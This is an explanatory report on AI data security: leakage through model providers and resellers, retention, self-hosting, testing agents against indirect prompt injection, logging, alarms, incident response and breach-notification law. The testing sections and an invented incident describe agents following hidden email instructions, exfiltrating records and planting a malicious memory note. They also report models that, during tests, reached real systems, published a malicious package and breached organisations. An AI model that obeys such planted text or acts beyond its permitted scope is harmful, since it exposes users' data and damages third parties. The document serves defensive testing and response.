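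MiniMax may be the lab Dragos left unnamed, but nobody has confirmed this. An automatic scanner wouldn't explain everything Dragos saw at that lab. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had revealed only the link's first eight characters, so KBY Technologies concludes that the person had a stored copy of the full prompt. But the person could also have found the link in a log that stored only links, and staff might have shared it while investigating Dragos's complaint. Either way, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

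### Three storage failures

A storage service with the wrong settings can expose chats without any break-in. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which offers access to many AI models, had left a storage area open to anyone on the internet. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives a total of 17.6 million files, though the headline *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts it slightly higher. More than 144,000 of the files, under 1%, were chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the rest included business documents.

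The exposure was accidental. No one has confirmed that criminals copied the files, but a stranger could have downloaded them before Cybernews found them. 302.ai could tell whether anyone did only if it had recorded every download.

Attackers can also hijack the session that keeps a user logged in. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a flaw that could expose one user's data to another account, though this is not evidence that criminals used it. A stolen session can expose old conversations as well as new ones, so an employee who deletes sensitive chats leaves less for an attacker to find, provided the service really deletes them.

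Internal assistants have the same problem. In March 2026 researchers at the security company CodeWall got into Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. They said they had used SQL injection to reach its database, which held tens of millions of chat messages. McKinsey replied that it had fixed the flaw within hours and that its investigation had found no evidence that the researchers, or anyone else without permission, had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true if the researchers showed that they could reach the messages without reading clients' information. The researchers reported the intrusion, and there is no known criminal misuse. A fix that programmers have known for decades would have prevented it, but the flaw was so serious because the database held so many messages.

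### How much employees send

The security company Zscaler reported in June that employees' transfers of company data to AI tools rose 93% in one year, to 18,033 terabytes (described in Palmer, 2026, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*). Zscaler based the report on 989.3 billion AI transactions that passed through its own cloud service from January to December 2025.

The 93% refers to company data in general, although Palmer's headline and summary call it sensitive data. Zscaler separately counted cases where text broke customers' rules on sensitive information, such as financial records, health data or source code. It recorded more than 410 million involving ChatGPT, up 99%, and more than 242 million involving the coding assistant Codium, up 100%.

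These figures describe Zscaler's customers, and part of the growth may come from new customers or new rules. A violation means only that some text matched a rule. The text may have been harmless, and the software, which Zscaler sells, may have blocked it. But the increases are large. Grammarly received the most data, 38% of the total, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. A policy that mentions only chatbots would miss Grammarly, which many people think of as a spelling checker.

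### Deciding what may be sent at all

A company should first decide which data may go to an outside AI service, because the service can't expose data it never received. Some governments have set strict rules for their own staff. Taiwan's October 2023 guidelines bar employees of its cabinet and the agencies under it from giving generative AI any information that is confidential, personal or not yet cleared for release. Under Hong Kong's July 2026 guide, officials should not enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms.

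Such rules protect against every later failure, including unforeseen ones, and they are easy to explain. But a ban on all personal data would stop the account manager from summarising almost any email, and some staff would turn to personal accounts. A company can instead divide its data into a few groups. It might allow marketing drafts in any approved tool and customer emails only in a tool with a suitable contract, and keep medical records and details of unannounced mergers away from outside services.

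The company also needs software that enforces the groups. Zscaler advises listing every product with built-in AI and keeping features that start automatically turned off until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise, an ordinary writing tool can start sending text to a model after an update, without any employee deciding that it should.

### Removing names and secrets first

Software can remove passwords, keys and names from a request before it leaves the company. This helps if any company that later handles the request is breached, because the thief gets only a placeholder. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, recommends checking prompts on the employee's laptop and blocking any that contain a secret. He works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for this, but Dragos's results support his recommendation, since the attackers found and tested some of the stolen keys within hours.

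Software can recognise many secrets by their format, such as AWS keys, but a password like "summer-garden-4" looks like ordinary text. Hiding a person's identity is even harder, because replacing "Priya Shah" with "Person A" hides little if the email also identifies her as the finance director of a particular company. Removing more detail gives better protection but can make the answer useless, since an assistant can't compare two contracts without the prices.

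The company has to check the complete request for secrets just before it goes to the model, or remove secrets from the mailbox and shared folders that the assistant searches. Checking only what the account manager types would miss the emails that the assistant adds afterwards, often on another company's servers. Removing the secrets also protects against other attacks, but it may take a long time if the company has years of old messages.

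### Direct provider or reseller

A company can buy access to a model from the provider that runs it or through a router or reseller. Routers save money and administrative work. The customer has one contract and one bill, can change models easily, and can switch providers when one fails.

However, every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes prompts. A customer with one provider has a 2% chance of exposure, but one whose requests pass through a router, a marketplace seller and a host has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059). Privacy settings are also harder to rely on over a longer route because, as McDaniel points out, they bind only the first company, which may not pass them on. One marketplace seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens of its own to every prompt.

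According to Dragos, a direct contract with a model provider exposes less data than any other way of using an outside service. The provider may still share data with partners or suffer a breach. Dragos also saw large American providers open links after a request, in one case more than two months later. A company that needs several models must also manage several contracts.

A company that stays with a router should choose the providers behind it instead of accepting the default pool. OpenRouter allows providers to store data by default, but customers can exclude those providers or restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. Dragos also advises testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces, where some of the cheap capacity runs on stolen keys.

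### How long the provider keeps data

A provider that promises not to train on a customer's prompts may still store them for months. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. The contract should therefore cover both training and retention, along with logs, testing samples and backups.

A shorter retention period reduces the number of old requests an intruder can take, but he can still read new ones while he has access. Suppose a company sends 4,000 requests a day and an intruder has access to the provider for 18 days, about as long as the period Phala gave. If the provider stores no copies, he can read 72,000 requests. If it keeps everything for 30 days, he also gets the 120,000 already in storage, for a total of 192,000. Zero retention is well worth having in this example because it would cut the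 loss by more than 60%, though it wouldn't prevent the theft.

If chats aren't kept, users can't reopen them and the assistant can't draw on earlier work. Security staff also need some records to find out what an attacker or a faulty agent did. A company can keep those records itself, for a fixed time and with few people allowed to read them, but then it has to protect them. Often it only needs to record who sent a request, when and to which service, without the text.

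A customer usually can't verify that a provider has deleted anything. The law may help in some places, such as mainland China, where rules in force since August 2023 forbid providers of public generative AI services from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user or unlawfully sharing users' records with others. But a legal duty, like a contract, mostly gives the customer a claim after the data has leaked. It is safer to assume that a prompt may be kept and to replace any secret that was in it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told users of three of those models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed.

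### Separation between customers

Most AI services store many customers' data on the same machines and rely on software to show each customer only their own. This keeps prices down and lets the provider fix a fault for everyone at once, but one mistake in a login check or a storage setting can expose many customers' data.

Some providers offer each customer a separate database or a separate encryption key. A separate database limits how many customers one mistake can affect. A separate key has the same weakness as the encryption at Vercel, because it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over an account that can decrypt the data. Either option usually costs more, and customers who choose it may get new features later. A buyer can also test the separation between accounts by trying to open a chat or file from one account while logged in to another. If the attempt fails, there may still be less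 obvious ways to reach the data.

If a company's internal assistant keeps every department's chats in one store, anyone who breaks into that store can learn about a planned merger or a disciplinary case. Separate stores for the legal and personnel departments would limit the damage, but the assistant could no longer search across them.

### Running a model on the company's own machines

A company can keep its prompts off other companies' servers only by running the model on its own computers. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can run open models, which anyone can download. Staff have to check the settings, because Ollama also has a cloud mode that processes prompts outside the company's computers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

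The purchase price is the smaller part of the cost, because the company takes over the provider's security work. The AI company NEAR AI (2026), for example, reports that in November an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to take control of one of its servers. From there the intruder reached an older system and downloaded account details for about 100 users and chat histories from 18 agents that still ran on an old deployment. The intruder could also have watched live requests, including some in a "confidential" mode that uses special hardware to isolate the data. A company that runs SGLang itself has to install the fix quickly and shut down old systems that still hold chats.

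It also has to check the software around the model. Many companies use LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to different models and can hold the keys to all of them. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours, according to SQLServerCentral. As with Nx, a waiting period for new versions would have blocked both, but someone has to read the security notices and exempt fixes like the one for SGLang from the wait.

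A company without the staff to run AI on its own machines is probably safer with a good direct provider. A company that has the staff can reserve its own machines for the few kinds of data it would never send outside and use a provider for everything else. Employees shouldn't have to choose between the two for each request. If only the assistant on the company's own machines can search the legal department's merger files, a hurried lawyer can't send those files to the provider by asking the wrong assistant.

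## Testing an AI system, detecting an intrusion and responding to it

Before releasing an AI system, a company can attack it to find out whether the limits placed on it work. Tests will miss some weaknesses, so the company also needs logs and alarms that reveal an intrusion, and a plan for the first hours after one.

### Planting fake records and attacking every input

Testers need a copy of the system with the same model, connectors and permissions as the real one, but with invented data. They seed each place the system can read with a few fake sensitive records, such as a customer with a unique phone number or a message with a unique password. If one of those values turns up outside the system, the testers know which record leaked.

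Testers then write hostile instructions into every input that an outsider can reach. The company's list of its AI systems should already name these inputs, but testers should look for any that are missing from it, because fields such as bunq's payment descriptions are easy to overlook.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose scenarios are a good model for such tests. Each scenario has an ordinary task, one place where the attacker can write, a forbidden action and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would miss the deadline, but planted records would not reveal the attack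 because no data had left the company, so testers also need to define forbidden actions.

Testers should count a failure only when planted data leaves the system or the system carries out a forbidden action. The model's answer is poor evidence, because a model may announce that it will send a file when other software blocks the transfer, or it may send the file and then produce a normal summary. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent's actions matched the forbidden one. Most scenarios also had a separate check on whether the answer hid the attack. Testers should investigate every unexpected message or web request, because searching outgoing traffic for the exact planted text can miss data that an attacker has told the model to encode or split up.

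Test results should be reported separately for each forbidden action. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an average attack success rate of 57% across five hostile tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files. The average doesn't show that the theft rarely succeeded but would have done far more damage.

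The same tests should include ordinary work, to show how much the defences reduce the system's usefulness. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, a defence called DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Testers should also take one of the system's access tokens and see how many records they can copy with it in an hour, because hidden instructions alone would not test that limit.

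### Keeping the test away from real systems

An accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows why test systems need to be isolated. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability and had told them they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environments connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

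A prompt can't disconnect a machine from the internet, so the company should block outside connections at the network and confirm the block by trying to open a public website. The only exception should be a server that the testers control and use to play the attacker. Fake customers need email addresses on a domain the company owns, or the agent may email a real stranger.

### How much a clean result proves

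If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker who sends 10 emails, each containing one attempt, has about a 10% chance of success, and one who sends 100, at almost no cost, has about a 63% chance.

If an attack fails in all n trials, its success rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which all n trials would fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A company that runs 300 trials without a successful attack has therefore ruled out only success rates above about 1%. At 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once. To bring that attacker's chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be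 under about 0.05%, and showing that takes nearly 6,000 trials without a successful attack.

Automated testing makes such numbers practical. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The upper bound on that filter's leak rate is 3/15,000, or one in 5,000 attempts. The result covers only answers to the user. An agent that can also send email needs a similar check on its emails.

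### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations understate the risk from a determined attacker because they are based on attempts no better than those in the test. An attacker can raise p by learning from each failure and changing the wording. According to NIST, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% when testers from the US and British governments wrote attacks specifically for a Claude model from October 2024.

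That model is old, but researchers found the same problem in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which a program revised after seeing the results. Averaged over several defences on a small open model, the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive ones 41.8%. Some of the defences that had done best against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones up to half the time. In *AutoDojo*, one filter stopped every fixed attack on every model, but new attacks got through most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones.

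An attacker can also practise outside the company's systems. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. An attacker might make 5,000 attempts on their own copy of a product and email the company only the one that worked. The company would receive a single email with a high chance of success, and its logs would contain none of the earlier attempts.

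Repeating the same attack is much less effective than trying different ones. When NIST tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after all 25. It didn't rise further because some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never, however often the attacker repeats them. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, all five attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. A tester who sends one text 300 times therefore learns much less than one who sends 300 different texts, although the formula gives both the same upper bound.

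The best test uses skilled people who can see what the system did and try again. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes came at a roughly constant rate, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. They could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause. Few real attackers would have this information. Even so, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.5% of the time, which would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier competition, a selected set of attacks almost always succeeded within 10 attempts against most of that year's models.

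A small company can't hold a competition, but it can have two or three people test the system for a week and record every attempt. It should repeat the automated tests whenever the vendor changes the model or someone adds a connector, because earlier results may no longer apply.

### The October 2026 test at Anthropic

Testers who attack only the AI system can miss an easier route through the software around it. On 26 October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find. Cathedral therefore had permission for the demonstration, though the two companies disagree about whether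 it followed the rules.

The agents got in through flaws in other companies' sales, HR and IT software, not through Claude. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) gives two accounts of what they reached. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of systems, and to data including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It says the researchers did not reach its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or users' conversations with Claude.

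The 12 hours probably cover only the successful part of the test, because Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral sells AI-driven security and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic has reason to play it down. Neither company had named the software vendors or the flaws when the story appeared, so outsiders couldn't judge how hard the break-in was.

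Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). This doesn't establish that Anthropic detected all of the activity. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A company with incomplete logs has to rely on the testers' account of what they read.

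A company's tests should therefore cover its HR, sales and IT software as well as its AI systems. If a vendor runs the software on its own machines, the testers need the vendor's permission too. The rules should require testers to stop once they have shown they can reach real data, and to hand over a complete record of what they did.

### What to log

Investigators have to be able to reconstruct what an AI system did without asking the model, which may give a false account. For each request, the company should record:

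- the content the AI read, with an identifier and version for each email, file or record;
- every tool call, including the exact search, command or change and its result;
- the identity it used, meaning the agent, the employee it worked for and the token;
- the data it sent out, with the destination, the time and the amount.

Together these records can link an email that arrived on Monday to a file stolen on Thursday. A log of only the employee's questions and the assistant's answers may not show the theft.

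The logs should go to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them, because an intruder may try to delete the evidence, as the one at Cloudflare did.

Companies also need to keep logs long enough to investigate intrusions they discover months later. On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, Anthropic began reviewing stored transcripts of its tests and found that its models had accidentally breached three organisations. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the intrusions dated back to April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had nothing from April to review.

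Because the full text of emails is sensitive, a company can keep it for perhaps 90 days and keep identifiers, tool calls and destinations for a year. Once the text is deleted, investigators would still know which document the AI had read, but they would need an archived version to see what it contained.

### Alarms, and why misuse looks like work

Three signs deserve an alarm.

**Bulk queries.** In the earlier sales assistant example, the busiest employee opens 60 records an hour. An alarm at 100 an hour would catch a thief who copies everything at once, but a thief who keeps to 60 could copy an employee's 2,500 records in about 42 hours without triggering it. The company should also count how many different customers' records each account opens in a week. If employees rarely open more than 300, an alarm at 600 would catch the slower thief after 10 hours.

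The company can raise an alarm when an AI system sends data to an address it has not contacted before. This works well for an agent that should contact only a few services, but badly for one that researches the web, because it opens new sites all day. It also misses data that leaves through a familiar service, as in EchoLeak.

An attempt to log in with a canary token, such as a fake password or access key, is a very strong sign of theft. Someone opening a planted link is weaker evidence. The alarm should go off when someone tries to use the fake secret, not when the assistant reads it, because an ordinary search may retrieve it.

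The placement of canary tokens matters as much as their number. If a company scatters 20 fake customers at random among 500,000 records, a thief who copies 2,500 records has only about a 10% chance of taking a fake one (1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095). If the company instead puts one fake customer in each of its 200 employees' lists, anyone who copies a whole list takes one. The company might still learn nothing until the thief writes to the fake customer's email address, perhaps weeks later. It also has to leave fake customers out of its own mailings and sales figures.

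An intruder who uses an AI system's valid permissions is much harder to detect than one who breaks in, because he can make requests that an employee might have made. For example, an assistant that searches the company chat for "password" may be acting for an intruder or helping an employee who has forgotten a login.

Comparing an employee's request with what the system did helps to detect an intrusion. An assistant asked to summarise one client's emails has no reason to search the whole company chat for passwords. Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' tool logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so software has to pick out the suspicious cases. A second model could do this, but it should see only the employee's request and the list of actions, not the retrieved emails.

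### Responding in order

When an alarm sounds, staff usually don't know whether the attacker stole a token, took over a laptop or hid instructions in an email. This order works for all of these:

1. **Disable the connection** between the AI system and the company's data. This stops further reading before anyone has worked out the cause. Staff should suspend the agent and not delete it, because deletion may erase its history.
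2. **Revoke its tokens**, including refresh tokens and login sessions. Turning off the assistant doesn't stop a thief who has copied a token. Staff should then check that the old tokens fail, since Cline's staff deleted the wrong one and left a working token exposed.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Someone has to suspend automatic deletion and copy the records of the AI product, the connected services and the network before repairs destroy evidence. The vendor may hold logs that the company can't see, so it needs a request the same day.
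4. **Find what the attacker read.** The later steps depend on this. If the logs can't settle it, the company should assume that the attacker read everything the system could reach.
5. **Replace every secret in that data**, starting with the most powerful. Staff should replace each one as they find it, since thieves tried some of Dragos's planted keys within hours.
6. **Check for altered memory or instructions.** An attacker may have left a false note in the assistant's memory, a changed setting or a scheduled task. The theft could then resume as soon as the company reconnects the assistant.
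7. **Notify** the authorities, customers and anyone else whose data or secrets the attacker may have. This comes last because a useful notice needs facts, but legal deadlines may already be running. A lawyer should join at the start, and an early notice can be incomplete.

Disabling the connection before copying the logs may alert the attacker and lose a little evidence about what he would have done next. That is usually worth it, because Cloudflare's attacker needed only three minutes to export its support cases. An accident can justify a different order. When someone has shared company data with a public AI app, *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) puts verifying the exposure and preserving evidence before containment. An employee who deletes the chat immediately may destroy the only record of what it contained.

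Disabling an assistant that 200 employees use also interrupts their work, so a junior engineer may hesitate to do it at three in the morning. The company should decide in advance who may turn it off without asking for approval, and practise turning it off.

### An invented case

Suppose the account manager's assistant can open web addresses, and the company has planted a fake cloud key in the manager's mailbox. An email with hidden instructions arrives on Tuesday morning.

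| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:40 | The manager asks for a summary of the morning's emails |
| 10:41 to 10:53 | The assistant follows the hidden instructions, searches the mailbox and customer database, and sends text to the attacker's server |
| 13:05 | Someone tries the fake key, and an alarm sounds |
| 13:12 | The duty engineer confirms that the key existed only in that mailbox and disables the assistant's connections for all staff |
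| 13:20 | She revokes the manager's tokens and sessions and checks that they no longer work |
| 13:35 | She suspends log deletion and copies the logs and the assistant's memory |
| 14:10 | The logs show that the assistant read 340 emails and 85 customer records and made 11 requests to an unknown address |
| 14:20 to 17:45 | Staff find six real secrets in the emails. They replace the two that open live systems by 14:40 and the others by 17:45 |
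| 16:10 | An engineer finds a saved "preference" that tells the assistant to send future summaries to the same address. She removes it and checks other employees' assistants |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The company sends a first notice to the data protection authority and begins warning customers |

The theft took 12 minutes and ended more than two hours before the alarm, so no response to the alarm could have stopped it. The 85 customer records taken were below the limit of 100 an hour. An alarm for new destinations could have sounded at 10:41, but an engineer who took ten minutes to respond would have prevented very little of the theft. Blocking unknown destinations would have prevented the loss.

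The response did protect the live systems, because staff replaced the keys to them 95 minutes after the alarm. It also kept the theft from starting again. If the company had reconnected the assistant at 15:00 without checking its memory, the next summary would have gone to the attacker. The company was lucky that the attacker tried the fake key that day, because someone interested only in the customer records might never have used it.

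### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the company in this example must report a personal data breach to its national authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach, so the company may have to file a report even if there was no attacker.

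European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In the invented case, that could be 14:10 on Tuesday, when the logs showed which customer records the assistant had read, but counting from 13:12 is safer. The notice would then be due by 13:12 on Friday. The company can send what it knows and add the rest later. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

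In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. A company should check whether this has become law before relying on the longer period.

The United States has no single federal law for all breaches of personal data. Every state has its own law, and which ones apply usually depends on where the affected people live, not where the company is. Most cover only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or a bank account number with its access code. Many also cover a username together with its password. A stolen list of names and orders could therefore require a report in Germany but not in most US states. If one of the 340 emails had a customer's driver's licence attached, a report might be required in those states too.

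| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data under EU law | 72 hours to the authority |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger organisations in important sectors, after a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| California | Businesses that hold residents' covered data | 30 days to the people affected |
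| New York | Businesses that hold residents' covered data | 30 days to the people affected |
| Texas | Businesses that hold residents' covered data | 60 days to the people affected |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Healthcare providers, insurers and similar bodies | No later than 60 days to the people affected |
| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material to investors |

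Most of these time limits are maximums, and several of the laws also forbid unreasonable delay. Some states also require a report to the attorney general. California requires one when a breach affects more than 500 residents, and Meta reported the Instagram takeovers to Maine's attorney general.

Many US breach-notification laws exempt encrypted data if the thief didn't get the key. That exemption is little help when the data leaves through an AI assistant, because the assistant receives and passes on readable text.

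If the breach happens at an AI vendor, the customer often still has to notify the people affected. The GDPR requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer "without undue delay", but a contract can set a fixed deadline, such as 24 hours. Without a fixed deadline, the customer may not learn of the breach for weeks, as happened to Notion after the intrusion at Fireworks AI.
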